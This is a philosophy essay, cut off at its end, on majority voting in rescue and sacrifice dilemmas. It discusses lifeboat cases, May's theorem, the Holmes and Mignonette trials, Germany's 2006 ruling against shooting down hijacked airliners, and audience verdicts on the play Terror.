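Henning replies that if odds matter this much, people should be able to vote for them directly, and that drawing one ballot at random then gives strange results. Suppose nine people vote to give the first island a 90% chance and a tenth votes for 80%. Before the draw, the island's overall chance is 89%, which nobody voted for. In another example, eight people openly vote for 90%. A ninth wants 80% and gets exactly that overall chance by voting for 0%. Henning calls her influence dictatorial. That seems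 too strong, since her vote can only move the overall chance between 80% and about 91%.

Strategic voting is also a problem for majority decision. Werner (2024), in *Rescue Cases, the Majority Rule, and the Greatest Number*, describes three sinking boats, one with three passengers and two with two each. The rescuer can go straight to the three or steer into fog, where he has a 50% chance of reaching each of the smaller boats. The four people on the smaller boats would certainly die if he went to the three, so they vote for the fog and win by four to three. The rescuer then saves two people when he could have saved three. Werner doubts it would be fair to give the four votes less weight because the fog offers only a 50% chance of rescue, since the voters' whole lives are at stake. He also shows that they could get the same result without fog by voting for a lottery between their two boats.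 With eleven boats of two people and one boat of 21, such a vote would pass by 22 to 21, and the rescuer would save two people instead of 21.

Werner's cases do not show that the rescuer should ignore the vote, since Henning already accepts that castaways may choose to save fewer people. But even when everyone votes selfishly, the larger group is safe only if the smaller groups cannot combine to outvote it.

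### When nobody can vote

Real castaways seldom have a radio. Without one, Henning thinks the captain should do what they would most probably have voted for. He compares the captain to a man whose friend's house is on fire while she is away. The firemen can save either her diary or her stamp collection. The man thinks she would be better off with the diary, but he knows she would choose the stamps. He phones her, but the line goes dead before she can answer. Henning thinks the man should still tell the firemen to save the stamps.

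Henning's captain asks what the castaways want in their actual positions, not what they would want behind a veil of ignorance. Unless the captain knows something unusual about them, he should assume that each would vote for their own rescue, so he should go to B and C.

The captain has to sail somewhere, so guessing what the castaways want is better than ignoring it, even though a guess about someone's wishes would be a poor excuse for taking her property. But he can base his guess only on the number of people on each island. He would make the same choice if he believed in aggregation, so the vote now explains his choice but doesn't help him make it.

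### One death against many fingers

Many people would save one person from death rather than save any number of people from losing a finger, but would choose differently if a large enough group were about to lose a leg. Henning tries to explain this by asking who should have a vote. Henning argues that people with very little at stake should have none, since otherwise anyone who disliked a person's haircut could claim a vote on it, and that people with more at stake should have votes in proportion. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, also weight votes by how much a decision affects each voter, but they give everyone affected a vote, so enough people facing the loss of a finger could outvote a person facing death.

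Henning counts a stake if it is close to the largest one, or close to another stake that already counts. Suppose that a life carries 100 votes, a leg 10 and a finger 1, and that one stake is close to another if it carries at least a tenth as many votes. One person may die, 11 may each lose a leg, and 120 may each lose a finger.

| Whom the rescuer can save | Votes | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| The one life or the 11 legs | 100 to 110 | The 11 |
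| The 11 legs or the 120 fingers | 110 to 120 | The 120 |
| The one life or the 120 fingers | 100 to 0 | The one |
| Any one of the three groups | 100, 110 and 120 | The 120 |

The first three results form a circle, which would be irrational if they came from one person ranking the outcomes. Henning replies that a different group votes each time, and different groups need not agree. This resolves the inconsistency, but the last result, which Henning accepts, is still disturbing. The person who dies could have beaten the 120 if no one else had been involved. The 120 get a say over her life only because 11 other people might lose a leg, which doesn't make her loss any smaller or the 120's any larger.

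### Why the vote stops at harm

Henning limits his argument to rescue. He considers a case in which someone could save B and C only by making A lose an arm. All three castaways die if nobody decides about the boat, so they all have an interest in reaching a decision, whereas A keeps the arm if nobody decides about it. Henning suggests that this difference may be part of why a vote is appropriate for the boat but not for the arm.

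He needs a limit like this because his weighted voting would otherwise let B, whose life is at stake, outvote A about A's own arm, even without C's vote.

But A's interest in a decision about the boat is smaller than it looks. If she knows that B and C will vote for themselves, she expects to die with or without a vote. Losing the vote leaves her no worse off than if no boat had come, whereas losing a vote on her arm would take away something she already had.

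The objection that someone would do better without a decision does not fully explain the limit on voting to harm people. Suppose A is drowning in the channel that leads to B and C. The captain can stop for her, or he can drive the boat over her and reach the other two. B and C outvote her two to one, and all three will die if nobody decides. A would therefore do no better without a decision, so if this were the only objection, B and C could authorise the captain to run her over just as they could authorise him to sail past her. Anyone who thinks they cannot authorise running her over needs another reason.

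A more promising reason is that the castaways are voting on how to use a boat that none of them has a better claim to than the others. A's body is not a shared resource of that kind. Nozick made a similar point with the example of a woman who has four suitors. All four care deeply about whom she marries, but nobody would propose that the five of them vote on it. Henning's example of the patient who refuses surgery also suggests that decisions about A's body belong to A.

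B and C could answer that Henning lets people take the captain's boat when lives depend on it, so he should also let them take A's arm. He could reply that a person's body is more fully hers than any property, or argue, as Foot does, that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. Either way, A must already have a right to her arm before anyone can say what B and C may vote on.

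## The overcrowded lifeboat: voting on who goes overboard

Ronald Dworkin imagined a lifeboat that will sink and drown everyone unless one passenger goes overboard. No passenger has a better claim to a seat than the others. Dworkin thought a majority vote would be "close to the worst method of choosing the victim", because friendships and grudges would decide it. He thought the passengers should draw lots instead. In *A Majority in the Lifeboat* (2010), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron agrees with him about how to choose the victim but denies that we can learn much about democracy from the example.

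### Six friends and four strangers

Suppose there are ten people in the boat. Six are old friends, and the other four know nobody on board. If the friends all vote to throw out the same stranger, he goes overboard however the other four vote. Assume the friends don't care which stranger it is and pick one at random.

| Method | Each friend's risk | Each stranger's risk | Number who drown |
|---|---|---|---|
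| Drawing lots | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Voting | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Voting saves no more lives than drawing lots, and only moves the risk from the friends to the strangers. If *f* of the *n* passengers vote together and make up a majority, each of the others drowns with probability 1/(*n* − *f*), which is a certainty for the tenth passenger when the other nine are friends.

Average risk doesn't explain what is wrong with the friends' vote. Someone who did not yet know whether she would be a friend or a stranger would have a 6/10 chance of facing no risk and a 4/10 chance of facing a 1/4 risk, which comes to 1/10, the same as if all ten drew lots. But she would gain nothing by agreeing to the vote, unlike the track workers whose prior consent made each of them safer. The six friends also never gave the strangers the choice of agreeing beforehand, and they already knew they were safe when they voted.

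Dworkin's point about friendships and grudges also covers only part of the problem. Six people who had never met could agree to vote together simply because six is a majority of ten. They would have no friendships or grudges to act on, yet the other four would have the same complaint. Each voter's life is at stake, and a majority can protect itself by putting all the danger on everyone else.

### How much the example proves

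Dworkin used the lifeboat to attack the idea that majority decision is fair in itself. Waldron lists four things that the example might show, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. It is silly to think that majority decision is fair in itself.
2. Majority decision is never fair in itself.
3. Majority decision is not fair in itself in all circumstances.
4. Majority decision is not fair in itself in circumstances just like the lifeboat.

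Waldron thinks the example supports at most the two weakest claims. He takes Dworkin to be arguing that it is a mistake to define democracy by majority decision, but neither claim would show this, since a method can be wrong for choosing a victim and still be right for making laws.

Waldron also tries to identify what makes the vote wrong, and is left with favouritism and enmity after ruling out two other explanations. The vote can't be wrong just because it is about a particular person, since voters elect particular representatives. Nor can it be wrong just because someone's life is at stake, since the justices of the US Supreme Court vote on whether an execution will go ahead, and Dworkin himself accepted that a majority might decide whether to go to war. Dworkin had argued years earlier that adding up people's preferences is unfair when the total includes their preferences about how other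 people should fare. Waldron suspects that the lifeboat example is a version of this argument, but points out that Dworkin had used the argument only to limit such calculations in some cases.

*Ronald Dworkin's Justice for Hedgehogs and Partnership Conception of Democracy* (Flores, 2010) quotes a reply in which Dworkin conceded much of this. He said he had meant only that majority decision is not fair in every context, and he thought it appropriate in politics when the conditions for legitimacy are met. Flores finds this incomplete because Dworkin did not say when majority decisions are fair. Flores suggests that people may decide by majority when they are not parties to the outcome. The justices may vote on a convict's execution, but if an earthquake trapped them in their courtroom and one of them had to die to save the rest, they should draw lots.

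This gives the right answer in the lifeboat but rules out too much elsewhere. Citizens pay the taxes they vote on, and Ruth, Tom and Peter all have to live with their decision about the bins. A narrower rule would forbid only votes in which the voters can put a grave loss entirely on one person and escape it themselves. Ruth loses little over the bins and may win the next vote, while the passenger who goes overboard dies and has no later vote to win.

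### Voting on a rule instead of a victim

Waldron suggests that the passengers could vote on how to choose who goes overboard. Some might prefer drawing lots, while others might think the sickest passenger should go if he is unlikely to survive anyway. Waldron sees nothing silly or oppressive about debating the two rules and then voting, and he compares this roughly to how legislatures vote on general laws.

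Dworkin had argued that a majority cannot settle whether majorities should decide, so it would be no fairer for the passengers to vote to hold an election, and then vote to throw out the cabin boy, than to vote him out directly. Waldron answers that this applies only when majority vote is one of the methods under consideration, and not when passengers are choosing between drawing lots and throwing out the sickest first. Dworkin suggested to him in conversation that the passengers would simply talk until the answer seemed clear, but that does not help much if they still disagree when the boat starts to sink.

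A more serious problem is that a majority can draft a rule to pick out one person. Suppose Nora, one of the four strangers, is 71 and everyone else is under 60. The friends propose that the oldest passenger should go. Their rule names nobody and could apply to any lifeboat, but everyone voting knows that Nora will drown. If the friends wanted to target the only man with a beard instead, they could propose a rule about beards. Requiring them to vote on a rule therefore gives the strangers very little protection.

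The sickest-first rule can work in the same way. If everyone can see who is sickest, the rule raises that man's risk of going overboard from 1/10 to certainty and lowers the other nine's from 1/10 to zero, so nine selfish voters would pass it. But unlike the rule about beards, this one has a reason behind it that does not depend on who benefits. Suppose the sick man has a 10% chance of surviving if he stays, and the others will certainly live if they stay. Putting him overboard leaves nine survivors. Drawing lots leaves nine if he loses and an average of 8.1 if someone else does, for an overall average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.19. The surgeon's case suggests that this gain may not justify killing him. Still, the gain is a reason the others could give him, and it would be equally good if only two of them had voted for the rule.

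As with the track workers, what the voters know matters more than how they word the rule. Ten healthy passengers could all have accepted the sickest-first rule before they sailed, but once they are in the boat, nine of them risk nothing by voting for it. Most political votes fall between these cases, because people can often guess how a law will affect them but are rarely certain.

### May's theorem

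Waldron thinks that Dworkin should have discussed the usual argument for majority decision, which relies on the 1952 theorem by Kenneth May that Henning applied to the castaways. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, *x* and *y*. Each ballot counts as +1 for *x*, −1 for *y* or 0 for an abstention. A voting rule turns any list of ballots into a result, which is +1 if *x* wins, −1 if *y* wins and 0 if they tie. May set four conditions:

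- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible list of ballots.
- Equality: the result stays the same if any two voters exchange ballots.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if *x* is tied or winning and one voter moves towards *x*, then *x* wins.

Majority decision adds up the ballots, and the outcome depends on whether the total is positive, negative or zero. May proved that it is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

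The proof starts from equality, which means that only the number of ballots on each side can matter. Suppose three people vote for *x*, three vote for *y* and four abstain. If everyone who voted switches sides, the numbers are the same, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If two of the people who abstained then vote for *x*, one after the other, positive responsiveness means that the first vote breaks the tie and the second keeps *x* ahead, so *x* wins by five to three. The same steps work for any other majority.

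Waldron thinks these conditions matter morally because each person's opinion should count equally in decisions that affect everyone. In a passage quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), he calls giving votes equal weight "a way of respecting persons". *Authority, Equality and Democracy* makes the related argument that few things become good just because most people want them, but that fairness is part of what makes an authority legitimate and, in politics, requires sharing power equally.

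May's theorem is about treating people equally as voters, but they can still face very unequal risks. Suppose throwing Nora overboard beats drawing lots by nine votes to one. The vote meets all of May's conditions. Under neutrality, the voting rule can't favor drawing lots on the grounds that the other option would kill a chosen person, yet Nora's right not to be killed is supposed to give her that kind of protection. As Waldron notes, Dworkin rejected neutrality for political decisions because he thought constitutional rights should bias them against some outcomes.

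Positive responsiveness is also doubtful here. If a passenger votes for *x* because he hates Nora, his hatred seems to be no reason to bring her closer to drowning. Waldron accepts this objection for the lifeboat but doubts that it extends to most votes on general laws. The theorem also doesn't account for how much each voter has at stake, or determine who should have a vote or which questions a group may vote on. It covers only two options, so it doesn't apply directly to a ballot with ten names.

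### Voting for what you want and voting for what is right

A passenger might vote to put the sickest overboard first because the rule will keep her alive or because she thinks it is right. Her ballot doesn't show which, but the sick man has very different reasons to accept the result depending on why people voted for it.

If people vote for their own interests, the total shows how many of them the rule would help. When six friends vote to drown a stranger, their votes show only that six people want to live. Votes might be evidence about what is right when they express people's judgments instead. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how good this evidence could be. Suppose that nine people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, and that they judge independently. The majority will be right about 73% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the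 majority will be right about 27% of the time, so majority voting makes a biased group less reliable than one of its members. The votes also need to be independent, because six friends who all follow the loudest of them contribute only one judgment.

People in a lifeboat are unlikely to vote impartially or independently, because they have a strong motive to believe whatever keeps them alive and can see which way the others are leaning. A passenger could ask herself whether she would still support throwing the sickest person overboard if she were the sickest, but whoever counts the ballots can't check her answer. The clearest evidence of a sincere judgment would be a vote in favor by the sickest passenger, who would then also have consented.

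A sincere voter needs one kind of reason for voting and another for accepting the result. In *Rights and Majorities* (1990), Waldron imagines voting for a lower speed limit in California because he thinks saving lives matters more than fast cars. If most voters disagree, he still thinks the measure was right, but accepts that the old limit should stay because the majority chose it. Majority support could not sensibly have been his reason for voting for the lower limit, since voting would break down if everyone reasoned that way.

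Suppose nine passengers sincerely believe the sickest should go overboard, and the sick man sincerely disagrees. They have listened to him and counted his vote, so they have met his procedural claim. That gives him more reason to respect their decision than a pact between friends. But if they are wrong about his right to stay, he will die because of their mistake, whereas a Californian who loses the vote on the speed limit can campaign to change it. Waldron has elsewhere warned believers in rights not to portray ordinary voters as selfish predators, and believers in democracy not to be casual about what majorities do to rights. The first warning is fair for most elections, but suspicion of voters' motives is more reasonable when every voter might otherwise drown.

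### The longboat of the *William Brown*

Waldron suspects that Dworkin's example is partly based on a real case, *United States v. Holmes* (1842). The American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg in 1841, and nine crew and 32 passengers escaped in a leaking longboat. About a day later, in heavy rain and rough seas, the crew began throwing people overboard. They killed 16 passengers and no crew members, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*. Another ship rescued the survivors the next morning.

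The mate had told his men not to separate husbands from wives or throw any women overboard. This was a general rule of sorts, but the crew applied it only to the passengers and never consulted them about it.

Alexander Holmes, the only crewman the authorities could find, stood trial for manslaughter. One of the prosecutors argued that the crew should have warned everyone, so that they could fix the principle of sacrifice by "common settlement". Waldron notes that this is the closest anyone in the case came to proposing a vote, which would have been on the principle. The defence replied that nobody could draw lots at midnight in a sinking boat, and that lots would have been less humane because they could have separated married couples. It also claimed that the danger had returned everyone to a state of nature, in which sailors had no special duty to passengers.

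Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that sailors must protect their passengers even after the ship is lost. The boat needed enough sailors to navigate it, but any sailors beyond that number had no right to save themselves by killing passengers. When people were in equal positions and had time to choose, he could think of no method "so consonant both to humanity and to justice" as drawing lots.

If all 41 people had voted, the passengers could have decided by 32 to 9 that the spare sailors should go first. Baldwin based much the same rule on the sailors' duty, so he would have reached it even if the sailors had outnumbered the passengers. He also saw a danger in letting either group judge whether a killing was necessary. If the sailors' opinion could justify killing passengers, then the passengers' opinion could justify killing sailors, whom they might outnumber ten to one. He therefore required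 Holmes to satisfy the jury that the killing had been necessary.

Baldwin added that if the person who loses a draw resists, the others may use force. This is much harsher than Kamm's view that the man on the side track may send the trolley back if he can. Baldwin's rule is easier to defend because everyone in a fair draw takes the same risk, but it is least convincing when applied to someone who never agreed to the draw.

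After about sixteen hours, the jury found Holmes guilty and recommended mercy. Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine, when he could have imposed three years and $1,000. President Tyler refused to pardon him, though the government later remitted the penalty.

### The cabin boy of the *Mignonette*

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic. Her crew of four escaped in a small boat with two tins of turnips and no fresh water. After nearly three weeks the captain, Thomas Dudley, proposed drawing lots to decide which of them the others should kill and eat. Edmund Brooks refused. Dudley and Edwin Stephens then chose Richard Parker, the 17-year-old cabin boy, who was very ill after drinking seawater and, unlike them, had no wife or children. Nobody asked Parker before Dudley killed him. A ship rescued the other three a few days later. Dudley insisted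 that Brooks had agreed to the killing, which Brooks denied, so at most three of the four were in favour.

The jury set out the facts and left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. The jurors accepted that the men had no real chance of surviving unless they killed someone. But they also found that, even if someone had to die, killing the boy, Parker, was no more necessary than killing any of the other three.

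In *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the judges held that the killing was murder and that necessity was no defence. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked who was to judge such necessity, and whether strength, intellect or something else should measure the value of a life. He objected that the defence would leave the decision to the people who stood to benefit. This objection would be just as strong if Brooks had agreed, or if nine people in a larger boat had voted to kill a tenth.

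Coleridge's judgment gave the four men no lawful way to choose one of themselves to kill, whether by lot or by vote. He agreed with the result in the Holmes case but thought it strange to say that people should choose a victim by voting "upon the subject by ballot", though Baldwin had recommended lots, not a vote. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

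### The man who withdrew before the dice were thrown

As Flores notes, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller drew on both cases when he invented a murder trial set in the year 4300. In *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (Fuller, 1949), a landslide traps five men in a cave, and they learn by radio that they will probably starve before rescuers can reach them. One of them, Roger Whetmore, suggests that they kill and eat one of the group, using his dice to choose which one. The others are reluctant but eventually agree.

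Before anyone throws the dice, Whetmore says he has changed his mind and wants to wait another week. The others accuse him of breaking faith and carry on. One of them throws for him and asks whether he objects to the fairness of the throw, and he says he does not. He loses, and they kill and eat him.

This procedure avoids the main faults of the friends' vote. All five men agreed to it when each had a 1/5 chance of dying, and Whetmore proposed it himself. The others can also say that his withdrawal harms them. If four men throw instead of five, each man's risk rises from 20% to 25%, and Whetmore might still hope to eat whoever loses. In an online discussion of *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, one reader suggests that he should be free to withdraw but should then get nothing to eat. Another objects that this still raises everyone else's risk, and the reply is that the others can reconsider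 whether to play at the new odds.

That reply is good. The others faced a higher risk only because they had lost a possible victim, and they had no claim to Whetmore's life unless his promise gave them one. They would have a stronger complaint if he had waited until he saw a bad throw, because by then they would have risked their lives for his benefit, but he withdrew before anyone had taken that risk. When he later accepted that the throw was fair, he was admitting that nobody had cheated, not agreeing to take part. The other four also could not settle the matter by outvoting him, since each of them was safer if his promise still bound him.

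In Fuller's imaginary court, Justice Foster argues that the men were beyond the reach of ordinary law and that their agreement took its place. Justice Tatting objects that this would make the law of contract more fundamental than the law against murder, and would let people enforce a contract by killing a man who had changed his mind. Justice Handy cites a newspaper poll in which about 90% of the public wanted the defendants to receive a pardon or a token punishment. Foster and Handy vote to overturn the convictions, two other judges vote to uphold them, and Tatting withdraws, leaving a tie that keeps the death sentences in place.

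## The hijacked airliner: a court's ruling and the audience's vote

The crews of the *William Brown* and the *Mignonette* killed people without any law that allowed it. In January 2005 Germany allowed such killing in advance, through a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, with its passengers, to save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down a year later. Theatre and television audiences have since voted by large majorities to acquit a fictional pilot who shot down such an airliner, an act the court had said no law could permit.

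### Section 14(3)

Parliament passed section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare in Frankfurt in January 2003. An armed man, who turned out to be confused and acting alone, had hijacked a light aircraft and threatened to fly it into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. He landed after the authorities cleared the city centre and met his demands.

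The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) sets out the conditions for shooting down a plane. The air force first had to try to warn the plane and redirect it. It could then fire warning shots, force the plane off course or make it land. It could shoot the plane down only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Only the defence minister or a deputising minister could give the order.

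The law named nobody, and a member of parliament who voted for it might one day be on the plane or on the ground below, so it was much fairer than a rule that the oldest person in a lifeboat should drown. But frequent flyers bore more of the risk than people who never fly. The six people who challenged the law flew often, and the court agreed that they could bring their complaint before a hijacking happened.

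### The court's reasoning

The court gave two grounds for its ruling. First, the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, did not let the armed forces use military weapons in response to a disaster at home, and it required the whole cabinet, not one minister, to decide on a deployment in an emergency affecting several states. Second, the law violated the passengers' right to life and their dignity. In 2012 the court relaxed the ban on military weapons but left the second ground unchanged.

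Article 2 of the Basic Law protects the right to life but lets parliament limit it by statute. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and the court held that no limit on the right to life may violate dignity. Everyone has dignity, whatever their health, their achievements or how long they have left to live. The state must therefore never treat a person as a mere object, which it does when it denies their status as a person with rights.

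The people on a hijacked plane are already helpless against the hijackers. The court reasoned that the state would also treat them as objects if it shot the plane down. They could not escape the decision, and they would die "as a means to save others".

The judges added that the minister would usually be guessing. A pilots' association told them that fighter crews can learn little about what is happening on board, even in good weather, and a cabin crew union said that the situation could change within seconds. Someone who only counted lives might still shoot, even if the hijacker was almost certainly bluffing. Suppose that a crash would kill 70,000 people in a stadium and 164 on the plane, but that there is only a 1% chance that the hijacker will carry out the threat. Holding fire would lead to about 702 deaths on average, while shooting would lead to 164. The uncertainty helps the court's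 case because it gives the passengers a chance of survival, which the state would take away by shooting down the plane.

The court then considered the argument, made by some defenders of the law, that people who board a plane consent to the state's shooting it down if hijackers seize it. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Unlike the track workers who voted at breakfast, passengers have not agreed to a rule just by buying a ticket.

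Others argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects every life equally, however short, and that officials could seldom be sure that everyone on board would die. It also rejected the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because that meant treating them as parts of a thing.

The judges left open whether citizens might have a duty to die when the state's survival depends on it, because such hijackers do not threaten the state's existence. They accepted that the state must protect people on the ground, but held that it may use only constitutional means. Foot's judge is in a similar position, since he ought to save the hostages but may not frame an innocent man to do it.

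The court took a different view of a plane carrying only attackers. Shooting them down treats them as people responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can save themselves at any time by turning away. If their intentions are unclear, they can resolve this by cooperating. The dignity ground alone would therefore have left part of the provision in force, but the court struck down all of it on the first ground.

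### Why parliament cannot amend the ruling away

Parliament could have dealt with the first ground by amending the constitution, which takes two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The Christian Democrats had already proposed amendments on the use of the armed forces. But Article 79(3) of the Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Article 1, including human dignity, however large the majority in parliament.

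Article 79(3) does not list the right to life. If the court had relied on Article 2 alone, two-thirds of both chambers could have tried to narrow that right and pass the law again. Because the court found a violation of dignity, even that majority cannot do this. In Hohfeld's terms, the passengers have an immunity as well as a claim, so parliament lacks the power to take their claim away.

The drafters of the Basic Law had good reason to distrust large majorities. In March 1933 more than two-thirds of the members present in the Reichstag voted for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The Communist members were in prison or in hiding, so the vote was hardly fair, but it met the formal requirement for changing the constitution.

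However, Article 79(3) itself came from a majority vote. The assembly that wrote the Basic Law adopted it in 1949 by 53 votes to 12, and it is not obvious why those 53 people should bind every later parliament. A defender can say that they gave up a power themselves as well as denying it to future majorities. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what dignity forbids, and in practice the judges do. Article 146 also allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether it could omit the guarantee of dignity.

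### The trial of Lars Koch

Ferdinand von Schirach, a German defence lawyer and novelist, turned the dispute into a courtroom play, *Terror*, which opened in 2015. In the play, terrorists are flying an airliner with 164 people on board towards a stadium holding 70,000. Lars Koch, a fighter pilot, shoots it down against orders and stands trial for murder. The audience votes on the verdict, and the actors perform the matching ending.

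Koch knows about the court's ruling and repeats several arguments the court rejected. He suggests that the passengers accepted the risk when they boarded (Schulze Zurmussen, *Ferdinand von Schirach*, 2026). The prosecutor asks whether the spectators also took a risk by going to the stadium. This is a good reply, because if going somewhere counts as consent to be killed there, both groups consented. Koch also knew that the passengers were trying to overpower the hijackers, so he could not be certain that they were about to die.

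The play's publisher collects the theatre results on a website, which by November 2025 covered 123 theatres in 32 countries and 603,129 theatregoers, according to Schulze Zurmussen. The television version aired on 17 October 2016. Franzetti (2016), in *Das (Fernseh-)Spiel mit der Terrorangst*, reports that 6.88 million people watched it in Germany and that 609,045 voted by telephone or online within a few minutes. At one London performance in 2017, Everything Theatre counted 196 votes for acquittal and 104 for conviction.

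| Who voted | Acquit | Convict |
|---|---|---|
| German television viewers, 2016 | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Austrian television viewers, 2016 | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| Swiss television viewers, 2016 | 84% | 16% |
| German theatre audiences, up to November 2025 | over 60% | under 40% |
| One London theatre audience, 2017 | 65% | 35% |

None of these groups was a representative sample of the public. The theatregoers had chosen to see a play about a trial. In Düsseldorf they voted by walking through a "guilty" or a "not guilty" door (Revierpassagen, 2015), so their companions could see their choice. The television viewers could vote in private, but fewer than one in eleven of those watching in Germany voted, and the votes for acquittal, about 529,000, came from less than 8% of that audience.

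The television majority was also much larger than the theatre majority. A popular actor, Florian David Fitz, played Koch in the film, and the broadcaster showed it within months of terrorist attacks in Nice and Brussels. The casting or the timing might have won Koch extra votes, but the counts cannot show how many.

### Wrong, but not to blame

German jurists complained that the audience faced a false choice. A German criminal court asks whether the defendant did what the offence describes, then whether the act was wrongful, and then whether he was to blame for it. It can acquit Koch because his act was not wrongful, or because he was not to blame for it even though it was wrongful.

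At the second step, he could argue that necessity justified the shooting. German courts do not accept this defence when someone kills one person to save others. In the Cat King case of 1988, a man had tried to kill a woman because others had persuaded him that a demon would otherwise kill millions of people. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that even a danger to millions could not have justified killing her.

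At the third step, Koch could admit that the shooting was wrongful but argue that nobody could fairly blame him for it in such a terrible situation. Many legal scholars accept this excuse in extreme cases, but it is not in the criminal code, and the courts have not decided whether it exists. Schulze Zurmussen thinks that a conviction is the more likely result, but that a real court would have spent much longer on this excuse than the play does.

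The court's choice of reason would matter greatly to the passengers. Under German law, people harmed by a justified act have to tolerate it and may not defend themselves. If the act is only excused, it remains wrongful, and they may resist. Suppose someone on board could jam Koch's missile. She would have to let it hit her if necessity justified the shooting, but she would be allowed to jam it if Koch merely had an excuse.

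A justified shooting would infringe the passengers' rights without violating them, whereas an excused shooting would violate their rights even though the pilot went free. The "not guilty" door therefore suited both people who thought Koch had acted rightly and people who thought he had wronged 164 passengers but could not blame him, and nobody counted the two groups separately.

A vote to convict was just as crude, since the judge in the play rules out a conviction followed by a pardon. Franzetti reports that the journalist Heribert Prantl, a former judge, objected that viewers could not combine a guilty verdict with a mild sentence. Thomas Fischer, then a judge at the Federal Court of Justice, complained that the film misinformed viewers about the law and left out the decisive question. Štepáníková (2021), in *Terror*, worries that audiences may not know how accurate a courtroom play is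 meant to be, especially when it refers to a real ruling.

After watching the film, students in Rotterdam first voted 79% to 21% for "not guilty", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Is murder acceptable for the greater good?* A law student then said that Koch should be found guilty but go unpunished, and the organisers held a second poll with that option. It won 53% of the vote, while "not guilty" fell to 33% and "guilty" to 14%. Two-thirds now found Koch guilty, with or without punishment. The poll was informal, and the discussion may have changed some minds, but the result suggests that much of the majority for acquittal came from people who did not want Koch to go to prison.

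### What 87% can show

In one respect the audiences were much better judges than the friends in the lifeboat, because their lives didn't depend on the result. Their votes are therefore more likely to express a judgment about what Koch did. Flores, who would let a majority decide when the voters have no stake in the outcome, might have trusted them.

Condorcet's argument requires voters to judge independently, but the viewers had all heard the same speeches and watched the same actor, so their 609,045 votes are much weaker evidence than 609,045 independent judgments would be. The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary people judge such cases better than the court did.

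The votes show that many people who watch the play are unwilling to punish Koch. They suggest that the court's ruling may have limited public support, which would matter for its legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense. After the broadcast, Deutsche Welle's *Hero or murderer?* (2016) quoted a former fighter pilot who said that God had not carved the constitution into a mountain. Gerhart Baum, a former interior minister who had helped bring the case against the law, answered that "the Constitution is smarter than us". The pilot was right that people wrote the constitution and can think parts of it are mistaken. But a vote on Koch's guilt is a poor way to find out which parts, since a voter can acquit him and still agree with the court.

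The size of the majority is even weaker evidence of how strong the passengers' right was. Koch did the same thing in every performance, but a little over 60% of the audience in German theatres voted to acquit him, compared with 87% of German television viewers. The passengers' right not to be shot down cannot have been weaker when the audience was watching on television. Only the passengers were entitled to waive that right, so the audience could not waive it for them.

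Franzetti objects to holding such a vote at all, because she thinks the commandment not to kill should not be negotiable by telephone. That seems too strict. People can say what they think about a right without endangering it, as long as nobody treats the vote's result as settling the matter.

### Objections to the court

The court's critics have better arguments than the size of the vote. Franz Josef Jung, a former defence minister, said after the broadcast that the spectators had dignity too, according to the BBC's *German TV terror drama asks public to deliver verdict*. He had previously said he would order a shoot-down despite the ruling. His point is that the state also abandons people when it lets a plane hit them. The court can answer that failing to save the spectators does not treat them as objects the way killing the passengers would. That answer depends on Foot's view that the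 duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, which the judgment relies on but barely defends.

Koch also probably does not use the passengers as a means, because unlike the surgeon, he gains nothing from their presence and would be delighted to find the plane empty. But Foot's trapped cavers could offer a similar excuse, so this defence is not decisive. The court also objects that the state decides on its own whether the passengers will live, and this objection applies even if they are not used as a means.

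Some German scholars defend shooting down the plane when the people on board are beyond saving. They argue that the state can no longer protect the passengers but can still protect the people on the ground, not that a short life is worth less. One of them, Volker Erb, thinks that someone with seconds to live and no hope of rescue asks too much if others must die to give him those seconds. Others reply that nobody has to give up their life out of solidarity. Erb's argument is strong when death is certain, a case that the court's answer about uncertainty does not address. It is much weaker when the passengers are breaking down the cockpit door and might still save themselves.

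Another objection is to the claim, common among people who reject any weighing of lives, that each life has infinite value, so many lives are worth no more than one. If that were true, the captain with the lifeboat would also have no reason to sail to the island with more people on it, even though he could do so without killing anyone. The legal scholar Armin Engländer accepts that all lives have equal worth but denies that this rules out counting them. The court could agree with him about rescues and still forbid the state to kill the passengers.

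Suppose the passengers can radio Koch and hold a vote. Of the 164 people on board, 163 ask him to shoot before they reach the stadium. One woman asks him to wait because she thinks she can get into the cockpit. The 163 have given up their own objection to dying, so the court's complaint that the state decides for them is much weaker. But like the workers on the main track, they cannot give up anyone else's objection, so the complaint still holds for her.

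## Experiments on groups that decide to harm someone

People voted separately on Lars Koch's case, but members of a cabinet, jury or hospital ethics committee discuss a decision before they make it and share responsibility for it afterwards. Psychologists and economists have run experiments to test whether deciding together makes people more willing to harm someone, either for the greater good or for their own benefit.

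### Judging alone, together and alone again

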